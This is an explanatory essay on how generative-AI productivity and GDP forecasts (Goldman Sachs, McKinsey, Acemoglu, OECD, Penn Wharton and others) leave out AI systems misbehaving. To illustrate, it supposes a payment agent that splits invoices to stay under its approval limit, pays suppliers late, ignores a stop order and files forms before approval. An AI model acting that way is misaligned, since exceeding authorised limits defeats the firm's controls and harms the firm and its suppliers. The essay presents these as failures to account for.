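# What generative AI productivity and GDP projections assume about AI systems behaving as intended

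## What do the projections say, and what would it mean for AI to behave as intended?

Generative AI means AI systems that produce text, code, images or other content. It includes agents, which take a series of actions with software tools while people approve few or none of the steps. Since early 2023, banks, consultancies, international organisations and academic economists have published widely differing estimates of how much this technology will add to economic output. The economist Tom Cunningham (2025) compared fourteen of them in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, and the estimated additions to yearly growth ranged from 0.07 to 30 percentage points.

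Most of the estimates assume that firms hand certain tasks to an AI system, the system does them for less than a person would cost, and output per worker goes up. This takes for granted that the system does what the firm asked and nothing else.

### What the numbers measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. Labour productivity is output per hour worked or per worker. Suppose the clerks in an accounts office process 4,000 invoices in 400 hours. If the office buys better scanners and the same clerks then process 4,800 in the same time, labour productivity has risen by a fifth. Some of that rise comes from the additional capital, in this case the scanners. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all the labour and capital used, so it rises only by the part that extra inputs do not explain.

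For the same technology, the TFP figure is usually smaller than the labour productivity figure, because cheaper production leads firms to invest more, and the added equipment further raises output per worker. Aghion and Bunel, whose estimate is on Cunningham's list, multiply TFP gains by about 1.5 to get long-run labour productivity gains.

A rise in the level of output also differs from a rise in its growth rate. If an economy produces 100 this year and grows by 1.5% a year without AI, it will reach 116 after ten years and 135 after twenty. If AI adds one percentage point of growth for the first ten years only, output reaches 128 after ten years and 149 after twenty. This is a one-off rise in the level, spread over a decade, which leaves output about 10% above the path without AI from then on. If AI instead adds the extra point every year for good, output is the same for the first ten years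 but reaches 164 after twenty, 22% above the path without AI, and the gap keeps widening.

Forecasters differ on which case they have in mind. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to lift US GDP by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. This is mostly a level effect that arrives slowly. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, also on Cunningham's list, sketched a scenario with an 18% rise in the level over ten years and a permanent extra percentage point of growth, because they expected AI to speed up innovation.

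### The headline estimates

In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (March 2023), Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise yearly global GDP by 7%. They also expected it to add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years, starting around when half of businesses have adopted it. In *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025), the bank's economists instead estimated the total gain, with labour productivity around 15% higher in the US and other developed markets after full adoption. The two forecasts are nearly the same, since 1.5 points a year for ten years comes to roughly 15%. Joseph Briggs still used the 15% figure in the 2026 Goldman Sachs podcast *How will AI impact the labor market?*, although he had raised his estimate of the share of US workers AI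 would displace from 6–7% to about 9%.

The consultancy McKinsey states its projections mainly in dollars. *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) estimates that 63 business uses would be worth $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year, or $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion with productivity gains across other knowledge work included. It also projects that generative AI would raise labour productivity by 0.1 to 0.6% a year through 2040. In the midpoint scenario of McKinsey's newest projection, *Agents, robots, and us* (2025), agents and robots together generate about $2.9 trillion a year in the United States by 2030, as quoted in Robotics and Automation News (2025).

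Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects much smaller gains. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates that AI will raise US TFP by at most 0.66% in total over ten years; the early draft that Cunningham quotes had 0.71%. Acemoglu suspects that even 0.66% is too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. When he allows for harder tasks, his estimate falls below 0.53%.

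Filippucci, Gal and Schief's OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?* (2024) estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Their 2025 follow-up with Laengle covered the G7 countries and measured labour productivity instead. It projected gains of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in countries highly exposed to AI, such as the US and the UK, and gains up to 50% smaller in several others.

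The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published two papers on this in 2025. In one, according to Cunningham, Misch and colleagues expect European productivity to rise by about 1% in total over five years. The other, *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), models the whole world and finds that AI could boost growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones.

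| Estimate | Date | Horizon | Unit | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs (Hatzius and colleagues) | March 2023 | Ten years of wide adoption | Level of yearly global GDP | +7%, almost $7 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs (Hatzius and colleagues) | March 2023 | Ten years of wide adoption | US labour productivity growth | Just under +1.5 points a year |
| Goldman Sachs, newest | August 2025, repeated 2026 | Full adoption | Level of labour productivity, developed markets | About +15% |
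| McKinsey | June 2023 | No fixed year | Dollars of value a year, worldwide, 63 uses | $2.6–4.4 trillion |
| McKinsey | June 2023 | To 2040 | Labour productivity growth | +0.1–0.6% a year |
| McKinsey, newest | November 2025 | 2030 | Dollars of value a year, US, agents and robots | About $2.9 trillion |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Ten years | Level of US TFP | At most +0.66% in total |
| OECD (*Miracle or Myth?*) | 2024 | Ten years | TFP growth | +0.25–0.6 points a year |
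| OECD, newest (in Cunningham) | June 2025 | Ten years | Labour productivity growth, highly exposed G7 countries | +0.4–1.3 points a year |
| IMF, Misch and colleagues (in Cunningham) | April 2025 | Five years | Level of productivity, Europe | About +1% in total |

The figures in the last column do not all cover the same period. Acemoglu's 0.66% covers a whole decade, while the OECD's similar-looking upper figure of 0.6 covers each year of one. Compounded over ten years, the OECD range comes to between 2.5% and 6.2%, roughly four to nine times Acemoglu's ceiling. These two estimates can at least be compared this way, because both concern TFP over ten years.

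McKinsey's estimates can't be compared with the others as directly. McKinsey counted lower costs and higher revenue for the firms using the technology, and if one retailer's better advertising takes customers from another, the first retailer's revenue rises but GDP may not change. The $2.9 trillion estimate covers one country instead of the world and includes robots, so it isn't an update of the $4.4 trillion estimate.

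Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman Sachs expected a global productivity boost of 1.4 points a year for ten years, which would compound to about 15%, but their headline figure for global GDP is 7%, and their note does not show how they got from one to the other. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* gives a long-run figure of as much as 15% for world GDP. The bank's economists then reduced it for forecasting purposes, partly because their existing forecasts already included some technological progress and partly because underlying productivity growth was slowing. This left an addition of 0.4 points to US growth by 2034. The forecast dates from October 2023, when Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023) reported it.

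Goldman Sachs's outlook for 2027 also includes a figure of 0.4, but this one measures the effect of investment. The bank expects AI investment to contribute 0.4 points to global growth, according to Business Today's *Global economy to grow 2.8% in 2027*. That money is spent on data centres and chips, and it counts towards GDP whether or not the finished systems do anyone's work well.

The evidence so far does not show which forecaster is right. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that AI's effect on aggregate US productivity growth had been small so far, and attributed the recent pickup to causes that predate generative AI.

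### Four parts of behaving as intended

A system is controllable if it does the task people give it, stays within what they have authorised, and lets the people responsible correct or stop it. Harm to outsiders is a separate concern, because a system can satisfy its owner in every respect and still harm someone else.

Imagine a firm that receives 1,000 supplier invoices a month and puts an agent in charge of paying them. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and sends the money. It may pay approved suppliers up to $5,000 per invoice. Anything larger goes to the finance manager.

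The agent does the task correctly if it pays the right supplier the right sum, once. Its reliability is the share of attempts it gets right. At 98% reliability, twenty invoices a month go wrong, for example because the agent misreads a decimal point or pays a duplicate. The firm itself bears most of the cost, in lost money or in wages for whoever does the checking, so the cost should eventually lower the firm's productivity.

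An agent can score well on reliability and still fail to stay within its authorised scope. Suppose an invoice for $9,000 arrives and the agent splits it into two payments of $4,500 to get under the limit. The supplier receives the right amount on time, so anyone counting completed invoices would record a success. But the agent has disabled the control that the firm relied on to catch fraud, and the firm may not find out until someone sends a forged invoice for $9,000.

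The agent might also work out that paying small suppliers sixty days late earns the firm some interest. The firm's accounts improve, but the suppliers take out loans to cover wages. Economists call this cost an externality because it falls on someone other than the buyer or seller of the product, which here is the AI service. The firm's owners might approve of the late payments, in which case the agent is doing what they want.

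Remaining open to correction matters once somebody notices a fault. On the third day the finance manager sees that the agent is paying one supplier double, and tells it to stop. If it stops, the firm has lost three days of overpayments. If the queued payments go out anyway, or the agent's next run brings back the old rule, the loss grows for as long as the fault lasts. This openness limits the losses from other failures but saves the firm nothing on an ordinary day, so an economist who studies only ordinary days will learn very little about its value.

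Any of these failures could happen without the system having sinister aims. The cause could be misalignment, meaning that the system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, or simply a mistake or a badly written instruction.

When economists do discuss AI's failings, they tend to mean incorrect output. In the 2026 Goldman Sachs podcast, Neil Thompson of MIT compared AI with a spreadsheet, which does a narrow job and almost never multiplies wrongly. He argued that AI does far more but is much harder to get fully right, so firms will struggle to build it into a process as a part that needs no monitoring. In the same podcast, Acemoglu said he would not expect wide adoption until applications were more reliable, with a partial exception for software engineers, who can check the work. An agent that splits invoices would meet both Thompson's standard of correctness and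 Acemoglu's standard of reliability.

### Three ways to assume it

Some forecasters state the assumption. Hatzius and colleagues projected their 7% on the condition that generative AI "delivers on its promise", and McKinsey's analysts expected a substantial contribution to growth "if worker transitions and other risks can be managed". Readers can see these conditions and disagree with them, but neither comes with an estimate of output if the condition fails.

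An assumption can also come from the data. For workers whose jobs AI would only partly automate, Hatzius and colleagues took the productivity boost from studies, published between 2019 and 2022, of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI. They warned that the results were hard to extrapolate to generative AI. The estimate reflects whatever went wrong with those older systems at those firms, but not what an agent with access to a bank account might do. It therefore treats agents as staying within the scope of their tasks, without anyone having had to decide that they would.

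The least visible way to assume that AI behaves as intended is to leave failures out of the equation, which gives the same answer as setting them to zero. In a passage that Cunningham quotes, the Penn Wharton group makes AI's effect on TFP depend on two factors, the share of economic activity that AI tools affect and the cost saving from adopting them. With made-up numbers, a share of 10% and a saving of 25% give a gain of 2.5%. If failures of every kind cost the economy 0.5% of output, the true gain would be 2%.

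Subtracting the full loss may not be the right correction. If the 25% came from work that people had already checked and repaired, it already includes some of the loss from errors, and subtracting the full loss would count that part twice. How much it includes depends on what the underlying studies measured.

Leaving AI failures out of a model also doesn't show that the economists who built it think AI is safe. Acemoglu's upper bound doesn't subtract anything for unreliable output at work, yet he raises unreliability himself when asked about adoption. Hatzius and colleagues were unsure enough of their results in March 2023 that they kept them out of the bank's baseline forecasts. Economists leave things out because they lack data or are asking a narrower question, and some omissions may understate the gains from AI. The Penn Wharton group warns that its projection excludes changes in product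 quality and new products, either of which could make the gain larger. Excluding new products doesn't imply that the group expects none, and the same is true of excluding failures.

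## How does a task-based model turn AI into GDP?

Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, reached his ceiling of 0.66% by multiplying four numbers, most of which he took from other researchers' studies. That makes his estimate the easiest to examine piece by piece. Cunningham's summaries show that economists at the IMF, the European Central Bank and the Penn Wharton Budget Model have since put their own numbers into the same formula, so anything the formula leaves out is missing from their estimates too.

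### Which tasks go to machines

In a task-based model, an economy produces its output by completing many tasks. Firms can assign each task to labour or capital, and Acemoglu counts digital tools and algorithms as capital, as well as machines. People are relatively better at some tasks and machines at others, and firms assign each task to whichever can do it at lower cost. Automation means that capital takes over more tasks.

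Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and enters ten invoices an hour, so each invoice costs the firm $3. If an AI system can enter an invoice for $5, the firm keeps the clerk on the task. If the price drops to $2, the firm gives the task to the system and saves $1 per invoice, a third of the old cost.

The saving depends on how far the price has fallen below the clerk's $3. The economists Jones and Tonetti show that when machines get cheaper gradually, firms switch when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch itself brings no productivity growth. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year in their historical data.

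Even a small allowance for the AI's mistakes could wipe out the saving on tasks that firms have only just found worth automating. If a clerk costs $3 an invoice and the AI costs $2.90, mistakes that cost the firm another 20 cents an invoice make the clerk cheaper. If the AI costs $2, the same mistakes cancel only a fifth of the saving.

Acemoglu lists four ways AI could raise productivity. It can take over tasks from people, help people with tasks they keep, improve machines' work on tasks that firms have already automated, and create new tasks. His 0.66% estimate counts only the first two. He sets aside already-automated tasks because generative AI affects different work from earlier robots and software. He also leaves out faster scientific discovery because he doubts it will happen on a large scale within ten years.

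### Hulten's theorem and the four numbers

Hulten's theorem lets economists add up savings across a whole economy without modeling every industry. In an efficient competitive economy, a small productivity gain in one activity raises total factor productivity (TFP) by that gain times the activity's share of GDP. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%.

The reasoning is that the economy used to spend 2% of its resources on bookkeeping and now needs only 1.8%. The freed clerks and computers can move to other work. In a competitive economy, a clerk's hourly wage already matches what an hour of the clerk's time would add elsewhere. So the freed resources add about 0.2% to output wherever they end up, and the forecaster doesn't have to know where.

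For AI, this gives Acemoglu's working equation:

TFP gain = share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu estimates that AI will affect 4.6% of GDP within ten years. He gets this figure by multiplying the share of US labour tasks exposed to AI (20%) by the share of those tasks that firms could profitably automate (23%). For the first number, he used ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of how much of each work task AI could complete, made with help from OpenAI's GPT-4. He grouped the rated tasks into occupations and weighted each occupation by its share of US wages. The second number accounts for tasks that AI can do but that would be too expensive for firms to automate. It comes from a study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, software that interprets images. Acemoglu applied their estimate to every kind of AI.

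The cost saving also depends on two numbers, the labour saving and labour's share of costs. Acemoglu averaged the results of a writing experiment (40%) and a customer service study (14%) to get a labour saving of 27%. Firms also pay for offices and equipment, so he used each industry's labour share to convert the 27% into a saving of 14.4% on total cost. This implies that wages make up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

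The early draft's figure of 0.71% probably reflects a slightly different labour share. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) cites 0.57 as Acemoglu's value, which gives 0.71% in the same multiplication.

Acemoglu then estimates GDP growth by adding the effect of extra investment to the TFP gain. If the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP, he expects GDP to rise by 0.93 to 1.16% over ten years. If firms invest as heavily as they did after earlier waves of automation, the upper bound is around 1.4 to 1.56%. He warns that the extra GDP from this investment doesn't make people better off, because they consume less to fund it. Using more electricity for AI systems would also add to measured GDP without being a benefit.

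### Where good behaviour enters each number

Eloundou and colleagues' ratings measure how much of a task an AI system would be able to complete at high quality. A payment agent that can follow the firm's spending limits but sometimes doesn't would therefore get the same rating as one that always does.

The ratings include a judgement about supervision. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, the Penn Wharton projection, uses them to estimate that AI could do around 1% of US jobs entirely, without significant human oversight, and 90 to 99% of the work in more than a quarter of US employment, with minimal oversight. If these systems need closer supervision than the raters expected, people will keep a larger part of each task and true exposure will be lower. According to Arnon, Acemoglu counts a task as exposed only if AI could do at least 90%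 of it. A task that falls from 92% to 85% because somebody has to check the result would drop out of Acemoglu's estimate.

Svanberg and colleagues' 23% figure depends on whether AI is profitable for the firm using it. A firm can account for costly mistakes it expects an AI system to make when deciding whether to buy it, so some failures could in principle lower the figure. But the firm has no such reason to account for costs that fall on others. The figure is also based on computer vision. A camera system that looks for cracked bottles on a production line has far fewer opportunities to go beyond what its owner authorised than an agent with access to the company's bank account. The figure may therefore be a fair guide to what AI costs while offering very little evidence about what agents might do.

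The 14.4% saving depends on the AI's output being worth as much as the output it replaces. If a report takes 40% less time to write but contains an error that costs the client money, the time saving overstates the gain. If such errors cost firms 5% of what they used to spend on each affected task, and the original measurements missed all of that cost, the saving would fall from 14.4% to 9.4% and the TFP gain from 0.66% to 0.43%. The 5% is made up, but it illustrates how a modest cost per task can remove about a third of the total gain. Arnon's projection leaves out changes in product quality, which include decreases of this kind.

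In the model, AI is capital with a productivity and a price. The model doesn't include any probability that this capital will do something other than the task. This is a sensible simplification for a lathe, but an AI agent chooses its own steps, so buying one is in some ways more like hiring a person than buying a machine.

The model also assumes that people behave as intended. Real clerks make mistakes, ignore instructions and occasionally steal, and employers pay managers and auditors to stop them. Economists can leave this out of the model because they measure wages and output in real workplaces, where bad behaviour by staff has already reduced output. Leaving out AI failures is harmless if they cost about as much as the human failures they replace. It may even understate the gains if AI makes fewer mistakes. In a French survey of employers using AI that Aghion and Bunel cite, 51% said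 a lower risk of error was one way AI had helped their employees' performance.

The omission may also be small because the model gives each task to whichever option is cheaper, so a firm that loses money on an AI system can give the task back to a person. In the long run, the firm then loses at most the saving it had hoped for and the cost of the experiment. If this happened at every firm, the gain would shrink from 0.66% to roughly zero, but it would not become a large loss. This argument holds only if the firm can see the failure, bears its cost, and can survive it and change course.

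### What the theorem's premises rule out

Hulten's theorem applies to an efficient economy, in which prices reflect the full cost of what people buy and sell, so it excludes externalities. Suppose an agent saves its owner $1 on each invoice by paying suppliers late, but the supplier pays $1.50 for a loan to cover the delay. Together, the two businesses are 50 cents worse off. A researcher who studies the agent's owner would record a $1 saving, which the formula would convert into economic growth.

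A forecaster would have to estimate the harm separately and subtract it, because it falls on someone other than the owner and measuring the owner's costs more carefully wouldn't capture it. Acemoglu makes a very speculative calculation of this sort for harmful new uses of AI such as deepfakes, but the 0.66% doesn't include it.

The theorem assumes small changes, so it doesn't cover large shocks. It weights each activity by its present share of GDP, which works well as long as the activity changes only a little. Suppose electricity makes up 2% of GDP. If power stations become 10% less efficient, the theorem puts the loss at 0.2% of GDP, which is about right. In a total blackout, it would put the loss at 2% of GDP for as long as the power is off. In reality, most factories and offices would stop, and the loss would be far larger.

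AI-run tasks could become like electricity in this respect. By the theorem's weights, a fault that stopped all of the affected tasks at once would reduce output by 4.6% while it lasted. The true loss would be larger if wages, orders and deliveries all depend on those tasks. How much larger depends on how quickly people could take the work back, which the formula doesn't include.

The theorem still suits Acemoglu's purpose. He wanted to estimate the effect of making 4.6% of the economy about 14% cheaper, a change small enough for the approximation to be reasonable. His estimate is an average for ordinary conditions. It is little guide to an unusually bad year, and he doesn't present it as a forecast of one.

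The theorem can account for some kinds of failure. Errors that a firm pays for itself reduce the cost saving in the formula, and forecasters lack only the data to include them. Harm to others and large simultaneous failures need a different model.

### Easy tasks, hard tasks and the lower figure

Acemoglu got his lower figure of 0.53% by separating tasks that are easy for AI to learn from tasks that are hard. An AI system can learn an easy task well because there is an objective measure of success. In a hard task, the right decision depends on many details of the situation and there is no such measure, so the system has to learn mostly by imitating people who do similar work. Acemoglu expects smaller gains from AI on these hard tasks.

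Resetting a customer's password is an easy task in this sense, because the customer either can or can't log in afterwards, and thousands of past cases show which steps worked. Advising a customer on whether to sell a family business is hard, because the answer depends on the family's health, plans and quarrels, and nobody may ever find out whether the advice was good.

Acemoglu classifies at most 73% of the exposed tasks as easy and assumes that hard tasks bring a quarter of the gain that easy ones do. The average gain is then about 80% of the original (73% plus a quarter of the remaining 27%). This lowers the estimated productivity gain from 0.66% to 0.53%, and the corresponding GDP gain is 0.90%. He calls the assumptions behind this adjustment speculative.

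This is partly an allowance for unreliability. A system that has no way of learning what success looks like will make more errors, and lowering the gain for that reason allows for some of them. But Acemoglu's one-quarter is a guess about how much less useful AI will be on hard tasks, not a figure derived from error rates. It would also cover a system that makes no mistakes but saves less time.

The adjustment also assumes that a firm always gains something from using AI on a hard task. This assumption is more doubtful for hard tasks than anywhere else in the model, since one reason a task counts as hard is that nobody can easily tell whether it went well. The assumption can be defended on the grounds that firms will drop an AI system that loses them money, but they can only do so if they notice the loss. A wealth management firm may keep using an adviser program for years, pleased with the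 time it saves, while its clients do slightly worse than they would with a human adviser.

Assuming worse results on hard tasks alone doesn't change the total very much. If AI brought no gain on them, the estimate would be 0.48% instead of 0.53%. If it did as much harm on each hard task as good on each easy one, the estimate would be 0.30%. Easy tasks dominate because Acemoglu classes 73% of the exposed work as easy. He treats that share as an upper bound, so the true share could be lower, and hard tasks would then count for more.

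The adjustment doesn't account for whether a system stays within its authority. Paying an invoice is an easy task by Acemoglu's standard because anyone can check whether the money arrived, so the estimate would include the full gain from the agent that splits invoices. A system that has learned from a clear measure of success may have learned only to do well on that measure, and the division into easy and hard tasks leaves out this possibility.

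### The same formula with other numbers

Aghion and Bunel accepted the formula but disputed its inputs. They preferred an exposure estimate of around 60%, from a study based on the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. They also objected to the 23% figure for profitable tasks because it holds the cost of AI constant for ten years. Svanberg and colleagues had themselves estimated the effect of falling costs. Aghion and Bunel found evidence that computing costs were dropping by 22% a year, which would make AI profitable for about half of the exposed tasks within a decade.

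They raised the average labour saving to 40% by adding a programming experiment that found a 56% gain. Acemoglu had left this experiment out of his main estimate because he thought its result was less likely to apply broadly. When he includes it, his estimated TFP gain is around 0.9%.

Aghion and Bunel's numbers give a TFP gain of 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, or 6.8% over ten years. That is 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's result. Their figure for exposure is three times his, their figure for profitability slightly more than twice his, and their figure for the labour saving about one and a half times his. Combining the lowest values they found credible gave a gain of 0.07 points a year, and combining the highest gave 1.24.

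Hulten's theorem, which applies to small changes, is also less reliable for their numbers. In their central case, 30% of the economy becomes about 23% cheaper, which is hard to call a small change.

Arnon changed less, keeping the 23% for profitable tasks as his starting point and using a labour saving of 25%, slightly below Acemoglu's. He expects the saving to rise to 40% over the coming decades. His exposure figure is 40%, twice Acemoglu's, although both used the same ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.

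The difference comes from how Acemoglu and Arnon read the rating scale. The scale has five categories for how much of a task AI could do: none, up to half, 50 to 90%, 90 to 99%, or all of it. Eloundou and colleagues also gave the categories scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 to make comparisons easier. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read these scores as percentages of the work, so he took a score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do only half the task, and he left the task out. Arnon used the original definitions and gave the same task a weight of 70%, the midpoint of the 50 to 90% range.

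A hypothetical occupation has ten equally important tasks. AI could do less than half of the work in each of four tasks, 50 to 90% in three, 90 to 99% in two, and all of it in one. The exposed share is 25% by Acemoglu's method and 50% by Arnon's. The choice of method can therefore double the exposed share, even before economists make any assumptions about how well AI works.

Arnon also models the timing. He expects firms to adopt generative AI roughly as they adopted personal computers and cloud computing, with AI's contribution to growth peaking at around 0.2 percentage points a year in the early 2030s. The share of GDP that AI affects starts at just under 10% and grows to around 15% over two decades, partly because the more exposed industries are growing faster.

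| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, central case | Arnon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of the economy | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 23%, rising later |
| Labour saving on those tasks | 27% | 40% | 25%, rising to 40% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% over ten years | 6.8% over ten years | 1.5% by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 |
| Separate deduction for AI failures | None | None | None |

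Two other academic estimates that Cunningham summarises have the same structure. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek estimated an 18% rise in output by assuming that generative AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work makes up 60% of the economy. They made no reduction for tasks where AI would be unprofitable. Bergeaud and colleagues, writing for the European Central Bank, had GPT-4 assess nearly 17,000 tasks in 220 professions and estimated a productivity gain of 3.5% over ten years for the euro area. They then lowered it to 2.9% to allow for how prepared each country is for AI and how much productive capacity it has, but still assumed that the AI systems themselves work.

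These economists rarely mention how AI systems behave when they discuss what might be wrong with their estimates. Aghion and Bunel consider whether their estimate could be too low because AI may also speed up the production of ideas, or too high because a few large companies control the data and computing power that AI needs. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) reviews the wider debate and finds that the sharpest disagreements are about the share of tasks affected, the speed of adoption, and the investment that firms must make alongside AI.

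Forecasters with limited time may have good reason to work on exposure first. Raising it from 20% to 60% triples the projected gain, and few economists would expect ordinary errors to matter that much. But the size of the dispute over exposure is no guide to the size of the losses from AI failures. Those losses also grow with exposure, because AI has more chances to fail when it does more tasks.

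Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in *Estimating productivity gains* that current AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over the next decade. When it later adjusted for how often Claude succeeds at its tasks, the estimate fell to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. This reliability adjustment removes between a third and a little under half of the original gain, a larger correction than Acemoglu's 20% for hard tasks.

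The adjusted figure is still uncertain because Anthropic relied on Claude's own estimates of the time it saved on each task. It also did not count the time people might spend on the task outside the conversation, including time spent checking Claude's output.

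## What do Goldman Sachs and McKinsey assume about the systems?

Goldman Sachs and McKinsey published their first estimates in 2023, the year before Acemoglu's, and neither used his formula. Both went through lists of what people do at work and judged which items AI could take over. They then used different methods to estimate economic growth from those lists, and made different assumptions about the systems.

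### How Goldman Sachs reached 1.5 points a year

Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues started with O*NET, a US database describing the work of more than 900 occupations. It sorts work into 39 general activities and rates their difficulty on a seven-point scale. After reviewing the literature on likely uses of generative AI, the economists judged that it could automate 13 of these activities, up to a difficulty of 4. In administrative work, for example, completing routine paperwork is rated 2, filling in a small business's tax forms 4, and running employee benefits at a large computer sales firm 6. They therefore assumed that AI could do the first two tasks but not the third.

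For each occupation, Goldman Sachs estimated the share of essential tasks that AI could do, giving more weight to important and complex tasks. It assumed that AI could not automate jobs with a lot of outdoor or physical work. It concluded that AI could do a quarter of all work in the US and 18% worldwide. The US share ranged from 46% in administrative jobs to 1% in the cleaning and maintenance of buildings and grounds.

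To estimate growth from this, they divided workers into three groups. They assumed AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half of the tasks (7% of US employment) and help workers in jobs where it could do 10 to 49% of them (63%). The other 30% would see no effect. They expected most of the replaced workers to find new jobs that were only slightly less productive.

For the workers AI would help, they relied on five studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI. In those studies, adoption raised yearly productivity growth per worker by 1.7 to 6.8 percentage points, with a median of 2.6. They estimated that the effects for all three groups would together add just under 1.5 points to yearly productivity growth for ten years. Growth had risen by about the same amount after the electric motor and again after the personal computer.

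Most of the 1.5 points comes from the firm studies. When Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI would replace nobody, the boost was still about 1.2 points.

The firm studies already reflect the effects of any mistakes the software made, but most of that software sorted text, recognised images or made statistical predictions. An agent with access to the payment system can make mistakes that such software couldn't, such as wrongly refunding every customer it predicts will cancel a subscription.

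The difficulty scale doesn't cover this risk either. It measures how hard a task is, which is little help in predicting what a system might do beyond the task. An agent could fill in a small business's tax forms perfectly and then file them before the owner approved them. It would still have completed a task with a difficulty of 4.

Some of the 13 activities are forms of checking, such as monitoring processes and judging whether information complies with standards (the example at difficulty 4 is a complicated insurance claim). The estimate therefore counts part of the work of catching mistakes as work that AI could take over. That may turn out to be right, but firms would have to trust the AI that does the checking. If they don't, they will need people to spend more hours on it, at least for a while.

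### What the sensitivity cases change

Hatzius and colleagues called their result highly uncertain and recalculated it under eight other sets of assumptions.

| Case | What changes | Boost to US labour productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Much less powerful AI | AI handles tasks up to difficulty 2 | 0.3 |
| Much slower adoption | Gains take 30 years | 0.5 |
| Slower adoption | Gains take 20 years | 0.7 |
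| Slightly less powerful AI | Lower difficulty limit | 0.8 |
| No displacement | AI replaces no workers | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Baseline | Difficulty 4, 7% displaced, ten years | 1.5 |
| Slightly more powerful AI | Higher difficulty limit | 2.4 |
| More displacement | AI replaces many more workers | 2.4 |
| Much more powerful AI | AI handles tasks up to difficulty 6 | 2.9 |

These cases vary what AI can do, how many workers it replaces and how quickly the gains arrive, but not how the systems behave once firms have them. Even the most pessimistic case is a gain of 0.3 points, because when a system can't do a task, the person who did it before keeps doing it. A system that does the task and also emails the customer list to someone outside the firm can leave it worse off than without AI.

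A defender of the note could reply that its cases with less powerful AI already cover AI that behaves badly. If a firm doesn't trust a system with tax forms and uses it only to summarise articles, the firm's output is the same as if the system could do nothing else. On this reading, the first row of the table shows distrust lowering the projection by 1.2 points a year, far more than most allowances for error would.

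I think this reply works for firms that know about the problem in advance, but not for a firm that mistakenly trusts its agent with the tax forms. That firm belongs in the baseline row, which doesn't include its loss.

Losses from mistakes, checking and unauthorised actions would most naturally reduce the productivity gain of workers who keep their jobs, which isn't among the three things the economists list as varying. If these losses cancelled a quarter of that gain, for example, it would fall from 1.2 points to 0.9, and the total would fall from 1.5 to 1.2. This change is smaller than most of those in the table, so it was reasonable to test capability and speed first.

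The more optimistic cases may depend more on AI systems behaving as intended than the baseline does. The share of work AI could do rises only from 25% in the baseline to 27% in the case with much more powerful AI, yet the boost to growth nearly doubles, probably because more jobs cross the 50% line and count as replaced. If so, much of the extra growth comes from jobs where no worker remains to notice what the system is doing.

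### If AI delivers on its promise

The projection depends on generative AI delivering "on its promised capabilities", a condition that Hatzius and colleagues repeat in several forms. The capabilities they describe are producing content that people can't distinguish from human work and letting people communicate with machines in ordinary language. An agent can have both and still ignore its limits, as the one from the accounts office does when it splits a $9,000 invoice into two payments. The condition rules out that agent only if a reader takes good behaviour to be part of what was promised, which is a possible reading, since nobody promises customers an agent that ignores its limits.

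They kept the result out of the bank's baseline forecast for a similar reason. They were too unsure how capable AI would become and how soon firms would adopt it. They note that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than its predecessor to give accurate responses, but they offer this as a sign of progress and include no error rate in the calculation.

The omission was understandable in March 2023. The systems they had in mind were ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E and Google's language model LaMDA, which produced text and pictures for a person to look at and couldn't take actions such as spending money. The omission matters more in the later revisions, because by then firms were buying systems that could act.

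### The revisions up to 2026

Goldman Sachs left the estimate out of its baseline for only seven months. In October 2023 it added AI to its growth forecasts, with a boost to US growth of 0.1 percentage points in 2027, rising to 0.4 in 2034, Advisor Perspectives reported. This raised its forecast for US growth in 2034 to 2.3%. By then, it expected AI to add an average of 0.3 points to growth in other developed economies and 0.2 in the more advanced emerging ones.

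The bank's two main reasons for the drop from 1.5 to 0.4 are overlap with its existing forecasts and slowing productivity growth. Neither is a reason to expect less from AI itself, so any allowance for AI failures would have to be subtracted separately.

Briggs and his co-author Devesh Kodnani wrote that the new estimates reflected a balanced consideration of the risks. Goldman Sachs listed the risks as the speed of adoption, AI spending that displaces other technology investment, the limits of what AI can do, and regulation. Harm caused by AI system failures isn't on the list, though it could be included indirectly if it led regulators to act.

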